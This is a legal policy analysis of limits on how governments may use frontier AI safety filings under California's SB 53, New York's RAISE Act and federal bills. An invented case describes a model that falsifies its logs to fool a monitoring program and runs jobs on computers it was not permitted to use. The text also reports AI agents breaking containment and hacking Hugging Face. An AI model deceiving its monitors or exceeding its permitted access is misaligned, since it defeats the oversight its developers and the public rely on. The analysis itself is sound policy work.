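# Legal limits on how governments may use AI safety reports

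## What AI safety reports contain and how a law can restrict their use

Several governments now require companies that develop the most powerful AI models to report accidents and dangers to officials. California enacted such a law in September 2025, and it inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026). The European Union's AI Act has its own requirements. The American laws apply to a *frontier developer*, a company that trains an AI model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A *safety filing* is any safety report, risk summary or other safety document that a law requires or invites a developer to give a government.

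An AI safety report gives officials information they could not easily have learned otherwise, and they may use it for purposes that have little to do with safety. Legislators can restrict those uses, but similarly worded clauses can differ greatly in effect. A company may have less protection than it expects from a statute that uses the word "confidential".

### What developers file, and with whom

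The simplest filing is the incident report. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, the form has four items: the date, why the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use of the model. The European Commission's template also covers what went wrong with the system and the likely cause, and leaves the definitive cause for a later report, as Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues explain in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026).

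California's reporting duty applies only to *critical safety incidents*, as the law defines them. These are harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces) that results in death or injury. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. "Catastrophic" means, roughly, more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. According to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, when OpenAI agents broke containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the state said the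 event did not meet the reporting threshold.

Companies use their strongest models for their own research, sometimes well before release. Under SB 53, the largest developers also file a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risk from this internal use, normally every three months. The law does not specify what details the summary should contain. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) suggest several, including how long models run without human steering, what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and how the company has stress-tested its safeguards. An outsider would learn far more about a company from a summary with these details than from the four-item incident form.

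Unredacted safety documents contain the most information. Developers publish their safety frameworks and model reports, but may redact trade secrets and security details. Under SB 53, the full text stays with the company, which must keep it for five years. A law that required the company to hand it over would give the government much more information, and limits on how the government may use it would matter more.

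A law may send safety reports to an emergency office, a commerce department, a specialist AI regulator or an attorney general. California chose its Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), whose *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page places the reporting portal under the state's cybersecurity center. The bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows that an earlier draft sent incident reports to the Attorney General, the official who sues developers under the act.

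### An invented case

Suppose a developer called Tamarack uses an unreleased model to write code for its next training run, and a separate monitoring program checks the model's activity logs for anything odd. In March, an engineer discovers that the model has been writing false log entries for nine days. The monitoring program classified the entries as routine while the model ran jobs on computers it had no permission to use. Nobody had set up a test to provoke this behavior, and nobody was harmed. Tamarack's safety team decides that the deception shows materially increased catastrophic risk, so the company files an incident report. The report gives a date, a reason and a one-paragraph description, and the box for internal use is ticked.

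Tamarack also has a forty-page internal investigation, which it does not file. In January, an employee had warned about the monitor's weakness. The team had also stopped doing the weekly human review of logs that Tamarack promised in its published safety framework. Under SB 53, a large developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a civil penalty, so anyone who reads the one paragraph and asks a sensible follow-up question will find a violation.

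Tamarack's incident is reportable in New York as well as California because, as Sidhu and colleagues report, New York's final law adopts California's definition. It would also be reportable under *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives that repeats the wording about deceptive techniques. It fits the EU's definition of a serious incident less easily, because that definition rests mainly on harm that has already happened.

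### Why officials might want the filing for something else

An attorney general would want to use Tamarack's paragraph to start an investigation that could end in a penalty. A procurement officer choosing between Tamarack and a rival for a state contract would want to know whose model lied to its monitor, and might reject Tamarack without giving a reason. An intelligence agency would read the paragraph to learn about the model's capabilities. A governor's aide in an unrelated dispute with the company could pressure it by mentioning that the report might reach a legislative committee.

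These uses are hypothetical, but the federal government does take an interest in what models can do. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the restricted release in April 2026 of Anthropic's Mythos, a model reportedly able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities.

That ability prompted the White House to consider government review of models before release. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed new agreements to test unreleased models for national security implications, and on June 12 the government barred non-U.S. citizens from Mythos and a second model, Fable. The directive came about two months after the restricted release. A summary of internal-use risk can contain the same kind of information about a model that nobody outside the company has heard of.

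### The clauses

Each line of drafting in the table is invented, and "the Office" stands for whichever agency receives the filing.

| Clause | What it does | Sample drafting |
|---|---|---|
| Use limitation | Lists the purposes for which a government may use a filing, or forbids certain purposes | "The Office may use a filing only to assess, prevent or respond to a danger to public safety." |
| Enforcement bar | Forbids using a filing to penalize or regulate the party that submitted it | "No agency may use a filing to penalize or regulate the developer that submitted it." |
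| Bar on evidence | Keeps the filing itself out of a proceeding | "No agency may introduce a filing as evidence against the developer that submitted it." |
| Bar on derivative use | Forbids using a filing as a lead to find other evidence | "No agency may use a filing to obtain other evidence against the developer that submitted it." |
| Firewall | Separates the office that receives filings from those that enforce, prosecute or gather intelligence | "No employee of the Attorney General may request, open or receive a filing." |
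| Data minimization | Confines the government to information that a stated purpose requires | "The Office may request only the information it needs to classify an incident and warn others." |
| Retention limit | Requires deletion after a set time, or once the purpose is met | "The Office shall delete each filing within three years of receiving it." |
| Public-records exemption | Lets a government refuse public requests for a filing | "The Office may refuse any public-records request for a filing." |
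| Limit on onward sharing | Controls whether the receiving office may pass a filing to another agency, legislature or government | "The Office may share a filing only with an agency that accepts these limits in writing." |
| Aggregated reporting | Publishes totals or patterns from many filings, with names removed | "Each January the Office shall publish the number and type of incidents, without naming any developer." |

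Some of these restrictions are weaker than they look. Sending Tamarack's report to a separate emergency office does not create a firewall if that office may forward it to the attorney general whenever it likes. Data minimization requires a settled purpose, but Sidhu and colleagues list the purpose of incident reports among the field's open problems. A report meant to flag an event for follow-up needs only a few lines, while one meant to explain the cause could justify requesting all forty pages of Tamarack's investigation.

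Removing names may not hide much either, because few companies train models of this size. If a yearly report lists one case of a model deceiving its monitor, people in the industry may well guess whose model it was. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a study of incident reporting for AI agents, recommends avoiding narrative text and using categories broad enough that each contains a sufficient number of reports. This removes detail that other developers could have learned from.

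### Secrecy from the public

A public-records exemption restricts only what the public can demand, though people often mistake it for a limit on the government. If the Office cites the exemption to refuse a journalist's request for Tamarack's report, it can still email the report to the attorney general, the governor's staff and a federal agency that afternoon without violating the exemption. SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public-records law and also lets officials send them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies.

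Secrecy and limits on use address different risks. Secrecy keeps Tamarack's methods from competitors and its weaknesses from hackers, but it doesn't protect the company from the officials who read its reports. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that publishing only high-level summaries lowers the risk of public embarrassment but cannot remove the risk that regulators will find a company's internal practices concerning. A legislature could also limit use without secrecy, by publishing every filing but forbidding the attorney general to seek a penalty based on one.

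Secrecy can also make misuse harder to catch, because outsiders who cannot see the filing have trouble telling whether it prompted an official's sudden interest in Tamarack.

### Evidence and leads

A bar on evidence stops a lawyer from putting Tamarack's report before a judge, but she can still read it and use what she learns. She can subpoena the schedule of weekly log reviews, find the missing weeks, question the employee who gave the warning in January, and win a penalty without mentioning the report. A bar on derivative use would forbid using the report for any of these steps.

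Such a bar is much harder to write and to enforce. The attorney general may say that a whistleblower or a newspaper supplied the lead for a subpoena, so the drafter must decide which side has to prove where it came from. The drafter must also decide what happens to evidence that investigators would have found anyway. A bar that covers the facts and not just the document could also be too broad, because a company could shield its worst conduct by reporting it early and in full.

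The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would restrict use more narrowly. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, materials that a developer creates only to prepare a report could not be used against it in civil, criminal or administrative cases, but the Secretary of Commerce could still investigate, issue subpoenas and assess civil penalties. If that summary is accurate, Tamarack's existing logs could probably still be used against the company, because it kept them for its own purposes.

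### Why restrict use at all

Most advocates of these clauses want candid reports. The developer holds nearly all the evidence, and it has reason to write vaguely if it expects to be fined for what it discloses. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposed safe harbors, which protect developers from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), whose recommendations fed into SB 53, cites evidence of low compliance even when reporting is mandatory, as with adverse reactions to vaccines, and suggests that safe harbors or other incentives could help. That evidence doesn't establish that fear of punishment causes underreporting, since doctors may fail to file vaccine reports for other reasons, such as lack of time. Aviation is a closer parallel because EU rules there combine a duty to report with non-punitive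 treatment of the reporter, as *Beyond Predictable Paths* points out.

How much a company might withhold depends on the incident. If a model kills people, the police and the press will probably hear of it, so the company gains little by staying silent. But in Tamarack's case, nobody outside the company knew of the deception, and the company itself decided whether it showed "materially increased" risk. A lawyer worried about the attorney general could have argued, without lying, that it did not.

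Another reason to restrict how governments use these reports is distrust of the state. *Beyond Training* (2026), drawing on aviation, warns that unless operators, regulators and investigators are institutionally separate, operators tend to suppress incident reports or regulators to politicize them. The law compels companies to file reports for a purpose the legislature had in mind, and an official who uses one to pursue a grudge is exercising a power that nobody voted to grant. The government may also still have the report long after the officials who promised to be careful with it have left.

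A simple objection to these limits is that a regulator that learns of wrongdoing should be able to act. Tamarack broke a public promise, but under a strict bar on using reports for enforcement, the attorney general might read the proof and be unable to use it. Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a scheme that relies on companies to manage risk and gives government the power to verify their claims. Verification is much less useful if the government can't act on a failed check. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* also recommends sharing incident reports with agencies that have relevant authority and expertise, and using existing regulatory powers to address the risks they uncover. That advice conflicts with its interest in safe harbors unless the limits still apply after reports are shared.

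Drafters can narrow the conflict. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* pairs its safe harbors with sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting, so that protection for honest reports does not extend to false ones. A law can also limit punishment while still allowing corrective orders. For example, it might forbid a fine based on Tamarack's report but let a regulator order the company to fix its monitor. If the law barred using the report to "regulate" as well as "penalize" the company, it would block both, which seems hard to defend if the model is still running.

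### Seven questions for any such law

1. **Who receives the report?** Tamarack's position differs greatly depending on whether its paragraph goes to an emergency office or to the people who could sue it.
2. **For which purposes may they use it?** A statute that names no purposes leaves officials to rely on whatever general powers they already have.
3. **Who else may get it?** What matters here is whether the limits travel with the document or lapse when another agency opens it.
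4. **Can it support a penalty?** The answer has to cover the report as evidence, the report as a lead, and the underlying facts.
5. **When must the government delete it?** Copies held by other agencies count too.
6. **What happens to an official who breaks the rule?** The law might provide for dismissal, prosecution, a lawsuit by Tamarack, or nothing.
7. **Who can change the rule?** An agency may be able to rewrite its own policy in an afternoon, while a statute takes a vote. In either case Tamarack needs to know whether the change would reach reports it has already filed.

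## California's SB 53: confidential reports without a ban on enforcement use

SB 53 sends incident reports to an emergency office, exempts them from public-records requests, and lets officials forward them to almost any part of government. It doesn't stop any of those officials from using a report against the company that wrote it. These rules are in sections 22757.12 to 22757.15 of California's Business and Professions Code and have applied since January 2026.

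Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents. Only a *large frontier developer* must also summarize risks from internal use and can face the act's civil penalties. A developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A startup with less revenue that trained a big enough model would have to report its incidents but would face no penalty under the act for failing to. In this example, Tamarack, the invented developer whose model falsified its logs, is a large frontier developer.

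### What reaches the state

The four-item incident form leaves out much that an investigator would want, including the model's name, the cause and the repair. Tamarack may amend its report if it learns more, but it doesn't have to. It can probably leave out the employee's warning in January and the lapsed log reviews, as long as the omission doesn't make the report misleading. The act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

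The report is due within 15 days of "discovering" the incident. It isn't clear whether the 15 days start when Tamarack's engineer finds the false log entries or when the safety team concludes that the entries show materially increased catastrophic risk. If the team deliberates for a month, the company can still file on time only under the second reading.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has a shorter deadline and must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The public-records exemption covers incident reports submitted to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), so the confidentiality of a warning sent to a police department would depend on other exemptions for police records.

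The definition of a critical safety incident excludes some very serious events. If thieves copied the weights of Tamarack's best model, the company would probably not have to report the theft unless someone died or was injured as a result. The same condition applies to loss of control of a model. Of the four categories of incident, only deception of the developer requires no actual harm.

According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, the July attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of coordinated agents. Pho reported that state officials nevertheless put it below the reporting threshold. The three harm-based categories don't fit an attack that apparently injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage.

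The deception category is more arguable. Agents that escape a testing environment may well have deceived their developer, but the category excludes tests designed to elicit deception and requires a materially increased catastrophic risk. Tamarack's duty to report depends on that requirement. A lawyer who had followed the Hugging Face decision could reasonably advise the company not to file.

In practice, the high reporting threshold is the act's strongest form of data minimization. Officials can't misuse information they never receive, but they also can't warn other developers about it.

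### Summaries of internal use

Because Tamarack uses an unreleased model to write code for its next training run, it must also send Cal OES a summary of "any assessment" of the catastrophic risk from that use. Summaries are due every three months unless the company notifies Cal OES in writing of another reasonable schedule. A company that made no assessment would have nothing to summarize, but skipping the assessment could violate SB 53, because a large developer's published framework must describe how it assesses and manages risk from internal use, and the developer must follow that framework.

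These summaries get a protection that the act doesn't clearly give to incident reports. Cal OES must take "all necessary precautions" to limit access to personnel with "a specific need to know" and to prevent unauthorized access. But the act doesn't list which purposes create a need to know, so an aide preparing for a dispute with Tamarack could say that he needed the summary for that.

The rule's wording covers "any reports related to internal use of frontier models", which seems to include Tamarack's incident report, since its internal-use box is ticked. But the rule is in a subdivision about the summaries, and a different subdivision deals with the handling of incident reports. If the rule covers only summaries, the act doesn't restrict which Cal OES employees may open an incident report.

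### Who else may see a report

Cal OES or the Attorney General may send an incident report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". The word "appropriate" limits only the state agencies, so as the text stands, a report could go to federal prosecutors, intelligence agencies and the officials who buy the federal government's software.

Before forwarding a report, the sender must "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security and the developer's cybersecurity. The sender doesn't have to remove anything, notify Tamarack, record the reasons or get the recipient to promise confidentiality. An official who briefly considers the risks and then sends the whole report has probably complied. CalMatters (2025) reported that lawmakers may get redacted copies, but the act lets the sender decide whether to redact.

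The act doesn't name the Attorney General as a recipient, but it authorizes the Attorney General to forward incident reports, which presupposes having them. The Attorney General's office would also almost certainly count as an appropriate state agency. So when legislators moved incident reporting from the Attorney General to Cal OES in 2025, they changed who receives the reports first but didn't keep them from the Attorney General. The Attorney General's office is also becoming more capable. Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that Attorney General Rob Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to enforce the state's new AI laws.

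The list of documents that officials may forward includes incident reports and employee reports but not internal-use summaries, which the same section also regulates. The legislature therefore probably meant the summaries to stay at Cal OES. Tamarack can't be sure of this, because the list permits some sharing without expressly forbidding other sharing, and the need-to-know rule doesn't specify whose personnel may have the need.

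The employee who gave the warning in January could also report Tamarack to the Attorney General. The act protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the Attorney General, with reasonable cause, that their company has broken it. She could describe the missing log reviews directly, and any restriction on Tamarack's own report wouldn't affect what she said. Officials may forward her report on the same terms as an incident report. They must consider certain risks before doing so, but exposing her identity isn't one of them, although the Attorney General's yearly summary of employee reports must protect it.

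| Filing | Need-to-know rule | Exempt from state public-records law | Express power to forward | Yearly public count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report to Cal OES | Unclear, even if the incident involved internal use | Yes | Yes | Yes, if Cal OES reviewed it |
| Internal-use summary to Cal OES | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Protected employee's report | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the Attorney General's own report |
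| Incident report made only to a federal agency | No | No, because Cal OES didn't receive it | No, federal rules govern it | No, unless Cal OES also reviews it |

### What the act leaves out

SB 53 does not list permitted purposes for the reports. The closest it comes is a legislative finding that timely reports enable the government to "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" to threats from advanced models, and "respond" could easily include a lawsuit. A September 2025 California State Assembly committee analysis similarly describes a mechanism for tracking severe events and addressing them promptly. A court might consult such statements to interpret an unclear clause, but neither forbids any use of the reports.

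SB 53 also doesn't bar the state from using reports in enforcement. The Attorney General may read Tamarack's paragraph, use it as a lead, and offer it as evidence if the ordinary rules of evidence allow. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill in Congress, would at least keep materials prepared for a report out of cases against the developer.

SB 53 doesn't limit how long the state may keep the information it receives. Its five-year rule for unredacted safety documents binds only developers. Cal OES could still have Tamarack's paragraph in 2040, along with every internal-use summary from the intervening years, although other state rules on records may require or permit disposal.

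The act also sets no penalty for an official who misuses a filing. If the aide in the unrelated dispute threatened to send Tamarack's report to a hostile committee, the company would have to seek a remedy under other law. If the aide did send it, the company might never find out, because the act doesn't give it a right to be notified.

The stated reason for secrecy helps explain these omissions. California's constitution requires the Legislature to justify limits on public access to government records. The Legislature justified this one on the grounds that publishing the filings could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That reason has little to do with protecting developers from the state, and the clause doesn't provide that protection.

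SB 53's confidentiality exemption covers requests under the California Public Records Act but doesn't mention subpoenas or document demands in private lawsuits. *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed in a private lawsuit by the Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other advocacy groups, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX as defendants. If the plaintiffs in a case like this demanded copies of SB 53 reports, the companies would need some other legal ground for refusing.

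### What it costs to report

A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to report an incident, files a noncompliant document, makes a misleading statement that the act forbids, or breaks its own safety framework. Only the Attorney General may sue for the penalty. The amount depends on the violation's severity. The act has no rule for counting violations, so if Tamarack skipped ten weekly log reviews, the maximum penalty might be $1 million for one violation or $10 million for ten.

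Using the lower count, Tamarack's lawyers could compare the expected penalties for reporting and for staying silent. Suppose they think a report has a 50 percent chance of leading the Attorney General to the lapsed reviews. At the maximum penalty, reporting has an expected cost of $500,000. If the company stays silent and the Attorney General finds out anyway, the company faces one penalty for breaking its framework and another for failing to report, or $2 million in all. Silence therefore has a lower expected cost whenever the chance of discovery is below 25 percent.

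A bar on derivative use would reduce the $500,000 to zero, so reporting would cost Tamarack less than staying silent, however small the chance of discovery. But it would also let Tamarack escape the consequences of a broken promise by filing one paragraph. SB 53 instead relies on employees to make discovery more likely, which gives the company more reason to report without granting it immunity.

These sums are small for a company with at least $500 million in revenue, but its exposure can exceed $1 million because SB 53 leaves remedies under existing law in place. The California Attorney General sued OpenAI under the Unfair Competition Law and a public-nuisance statute, according to the complaint's caption, and sought an injunction as well as penalties. SB 53's cap would do little to reassure a developer worried about that kind of suit. The developer would also worry about customers and investors,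 because the act doesn't protect it from them if the facts come out.

### When a report goes to Washington

When Cal OES forwards a report to a federal agency, a different secrecy law applies. California's Public Records Act generally lets a state agency share an exempt record with another government agency without losing the exemption, if the recipient agrees to keep it confidential. SB 53 doesn't require Cal OES to get that agreement, though a careful official would get it anyway.

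The federal copy is then subject to the Freedom of Information Act, the federal public-records law, and a California statute can't add an exemption to that law. The federal agency could probably withhold much of Tamarack's report as confidential commercial information, but the decision would be the agency's, and it might weigh the company's interests differently than Cal OES would. California would also have little practical control over how the agency used the report internally.

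SB 53 has a second federal route, in which the developer need not send the report to California. Cal OES may adopt a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards developers can follow instead. Those standards must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and the document must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. Once a developer declares to Cal OES that it will use the federal standard, meeting that standard counts as complying with California's incident-reporting section, and failing to meet it counts as a violation of California law. This lasts until the developer withdraws its declaration or Cal OES revokes the designation, which it must do if the federal document no longer qualifies.

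If Tamarack had chosen this route, its March report would have gone to a federal agency, and Cal OES might never have seen it. California's exemption wouldn't have covered the report, the state's rule on considering trade secrets before forwarding wouldn't have bound the agency, and the state's yearly count would probably have omitted the incident. Tamarack would still have had to send Cal OES the internal-use summary, because section 22757.12 requires it and the federal route replaces only section 22757.13. The incident report could therefore have fallen under federal rules while the summary of the same deception stayed under state rules.

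Possible candidates for designation appeared in October 2026. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), a White House task force assigned a senior Pentagon official, Emil Michael, to design a federal channel for AI developers to report incidents. A day later, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and two federal security agencies issued voluntary practices for incident readiness and response.

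SB 53 allows Cal OES to designate guidance documents, so voluntary practices could be eligible if they contain reporting standards at least roughly as strict as the state's. Once designated, they would be enforceable in California against any developer that chose to rely on them. Under the process that Michael is designing, a developer would want to know whether the Pentagon staff who buy AI models could read the incident reports of companies bidding for contracts. SB 53 doesn't require that question to be answered before designation.

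SB 53 doesn't apply to the extent that it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal entity. A contract that forbade Tamarack to disclose incidents involving a government project could therefore prevent the company from reporting them to Cal OES.

### Hiding a company in a group of five

From January 1, 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated" information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The exemption for the underlying filings doesn't cover this report. The act bars the report from including details that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It doesn't define "anonymized" or set a minimum number of incidents for publication.

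The numbers of developers and reported incidents are likely to be tiny. Suppose there are five large developers, the number of companies in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's lawsuit, and one of them reports the year's only incident, in which a model deceived its developer during internal use. A reader who sees that incident in the yearly report and has no other information would give each company a 20 percent chance of being the source. A rival knows that it didn't file the report, which leaves four candidates, or three if two rivals tell each other they didn't file it.

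In April, a Tamarack engineer gives a talk on models that falsify their logs. If readers think such a talk is eight times as likely from a company that has just had this problem as from one that hasn't, the ordinary reader's odds that Tamarack was the source rise from 1:4 to 8:4, a probability of two in three.

| Reader | Chance that Tamarack was the source | After the talk |
|---|---|---|
| Member of the public | 20% | 67% |
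| One rival that filed nothing | 25% | 73% |
| Two such rivals comparing notes | 33% | 80% |

Having three incidents in the year doesn't necessarily make the companies harder to identify. If each incident came from a different one of the five developers, any given company has a 60 percent chance of having filed a report, before readers consider any clues. A company that filed one of the three knows that two of its four competitors filed the others. And if newspapers have already tied two of the incidents to named companies, readers can concentrate on the third. The press often makes such connections. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's complaint, for example, cites news stories that connect particular AI incidents with OpenAI or Anthropic by name.

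Statistical agencies have long dealt with this problem, especially when they publish figures about industries with few firms. A common rule is to withhold a figure unless at least three firms contributed to it, because if only two did, each could subtract its own number and learn the other's. Agencies also withhold a second figure when readers could otherwise work out the first by subtracting the published figures from a total.

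Under a three-firm rule, Cal OES would publish no breakdown in a year with one or two incidents, and in most years with three. It could pool several years. If there were two incidents in 2027, one in 2028 and three in 2029, from four developers in all, Cal OES could publish the total of six. But suppose four of those incidents involved deception and came from three developers, and the other two came from the fourth. Readers could subtract the deception figure from the total to get the fourth developer's count, so the agency would have to drop the breakdown.

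Overlapping periods create a similar leak. If the 2027–2029 total is six and the 2028–2030 total is five, anyone who knows that 2027 had two incidents can work out that 2030 had one. Pooled periods therefore shouldn't overlap. In years without a pooled total, Cal OES could meet its yearly duty by stating that too few developers had reported for it to release a number and by giving general advice on prevention.

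This protection would mainly withhold information from the public, since legislators can get the underlying reports through the forwarding power. "Fewer than three developers" could mean zero, which would be important to know because it would suggest either that the models are behaving well or that the threshold is much too high. Cal OES could withhold less by publishing lessons separately from statistics. For example, it could warn that models can falsify the logs their monitors rely on, without giving a date or an incident count. This would help other developers while making the source harder for them to trace.

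### The first year of reporting

Cal OES has opened a secure portal where developers and the public can report incidents and developers can file their internal-use summaries. Its page about the portal doesn't give the number of filings or mention any regulations, including any that designate a federal rule. The agency's yearly report, due in January, should give the first official indication of how many incidents it has reviewed, unless it withholds the figure to protect a developer's identity.

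Much more is public about incidents that SB 53 didn't cover. As GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes, people learned of the recent incidents from independent research and from disclosures by AI companies, breached companies and government evaluators. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face attack even though California's threshold didn't require a report. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August the company also asked California to strengthen SB 53.

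The Attorney General got information by subpoena instead. His complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also alleges that the company obstructed the investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the same allegations, which no court has tested yet.

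If the allegations are right, advocates of an enforcement bar could cite them as an example of a company becoming less candid when dealing with an official who can sue it. But OpenAI was already under investigation when it gave those answers, so its conduct is little evidence of what it would have written in a routine report, or of whether it would have told an office without enforcement powers about all 80 events. The case does show that the Attorney General can pursue a developer without any SB 53 report, so a limit on the use of those reports would protect a company less than it might hope.

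### In defense of California's approach

Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* presented the July 2025 version of SB 53 as a transparency requirement for the largest AI companies. The bill's loose rules on official use make more sense given that purpose. Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which early rules may entrench bad policy and late ones may leave the public exposed. They see SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later laws. Legislators can't learn from reports that stay at Cal OES, which is a good argument for letting the agency forward them.

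Speed is another argument for requiring Cal OES only to consider the risks before deciding freely whether to share a report. If a model were attacking hospital networks, Cal OES would need to call federal cybersecurity officials immediately, without spending a day negotiating how they might use the report. This argument is much weaker for the routine transfer of a six-month-old report, and the Legislature could have written a stricter rule for such transfers.

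Allowing reports to be used in enforcement also helps hold developers to their safety frameworks. If the Attorney General couldn't act on Tamarack's own report of its missed log reviews, rivals that paid for the reviews they had promised would be at a disadvantage. The act reduces the threat of enforcement by sending the report first to an agency that can't sue, capping the penalty, and excusing reasonable statements made in good faith. These protections may be enough to make honest reporting tolerable for a developer with a well-run safety program.

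Confidentiality is probably not enough for a company in Tamarack's position, whose candor matters most. GovAI recommends piloting safe harbors to encourage early, candid reports, alongside mandatory reporting of near misses. The two proposals belong together because near misses leave fewer traces for outsiders to find, so the state would depend even more on a company's willingness to report them.

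California may soon expand reporting. According to Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026), the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), issued in September, sought recommendations on subjects including expanded incident reporting. The resulting proposals, which drew on consultation with Cal OES, were announced in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They would widen incident reporting and create powers to order an emergency shutdown of a model and to cap the use of AI that designs its own successors. None of the announcement's three main proposals would limit how officials use the additional reports.

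Under those proposals, Tamarack's paragraph could contribute to an order stopping its most valuable internal project, which would hurt the company far more than a $1 million penalty. Moses notes that California bills usually take effect the following January, so most changes passed in 2027 would begin in 2028. SB 53 does not guarantee that reports filed before then will stay under the old rules, and it sets no deadline for deleting them.

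## New York, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act: reports that reach attorneys general

In California, incident reports go to an office that can't sue, but officials may forward them. New York and Illinois copied much of California's law but gave their attorneys general a larger role in reporting. In Congress, the July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act would let any state attorney general sign up to receive the reports and sue the companies that wrote them.

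Both state laws take effect on January 1, 2027, so suppose that Tamarack's model falsified its logs in March of that year.

### New York's financial regulator

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* puts the office that receives reports inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Large developers pay the office's costs. After a hearing, the office can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to register or to correct false registration details. The office can't fine Tamarack for skipping log reviews or hiding an incident. The attorney general has to sue, and can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

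The act covers a model only if someone develops, deploys or operates it at least partly in New York. Tamarack hasn't released its model, so New York wouldn't be entitled to a report if all the work took place in California. Suppose, then, that some of the company's engineers run the model from an office in Manhattan.

The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) requires a form with the same four items as California's, but the deadline is 72 hours. The 72 hours start when the company determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Tamarack's safety team therefore couldn't safely deliberate for a month, as it might in California. The team could still argue about when it had reason to believe that the deception met the definition of an incident.

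The office may send the report to "other governmental entities". The act lists factors to weigh, such as the incident's severity and the need for coordination, but the list is expressly open-ended. The office "shall consider" sending reports to the attorney general, "as appropriate". An official who considers it and decides against it has complied, and needn't record why. Still, the office has to consider forwarding every report, whereas in California somebody has to think of doing so unprompted. New York's office and the attorney general could easily settle the question once by agreeing that the attorney general gets every report.

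The same power covers summaries of risk from internal use, which California's forwarding clause does not cover. New York's attorney general could therefore receive Tamarack's quarterly risk summary for a model the public doesn't know about.

New York gives the developer's interests less weight than California does. In California, the sender must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, security and public safety, while New York's office "may consider, at its discretion" the same risks. The New York clause has almost no legal effect, since an office is usually free to consider such risks without it.

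New York's rule on access inside the office is also looser than California's. California limits internal-use reports to personnel with a specific need to know, which depends on their jobs. New York limits them to personnel "authorized to know", and the department can presumably authorize whomever it likes. The superintendent, who runs the department, could authorize bank examiners, who could then use Tamarack's summary to judge whether a bank should rely on the company's models. That might be a sensible use, but Tamarack would have had no reason to expect it when it wrote a summary about catastrophic risk.

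The act has no use limitation, enforcement bar or retention limit. A developer could argue that the legislature's findings imply a limit, because they describe reporting as a way for the government "to monitor effectively" and don't repeat California's reference to responding. This argument is weak because the operative text names the attorney general as a likely recipient.

### Secrecy that follows the report

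New York improves on California in one respect. When the office shares a report with another governmental entity, the act exempts the shared copy from New York's public-records law, whereas California exempts it only if the recipient agrees to keep it confidential. Neither state's exemption binds a federal agency or another state.

The exemption for internal-use summaries contains what looks like a drafting mistake. It covers reports of internal-use risk "pursuant to section fourteen hundred twenty-one", but developers file their summaries under section 1422. Section 1421 covers documents that developers publish. On a literal reading, the clause would protect public documents and leave the confidential summaries unprotected. Until the legislature corrects the number, a journalist could argue that the summaries should be released. But a court would probably read the clause as the legislature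 must have intended, and the office could also invoke the general exemption for trade secrets.

From 2028, the office must also publish anonymized and aggregated information about incidents each year, however few companies or incidents it covers. It must separately publish a list of registered large developers, which gives readers most of the candidates for any incident in the yearly report. Readers may also be able to narrow the candidates by comparing states. If California counted two incidents in a period and New York counted one, readers might infer that the additional incident involved a model with no presence in New York.

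### More content, and a copy of federal reports

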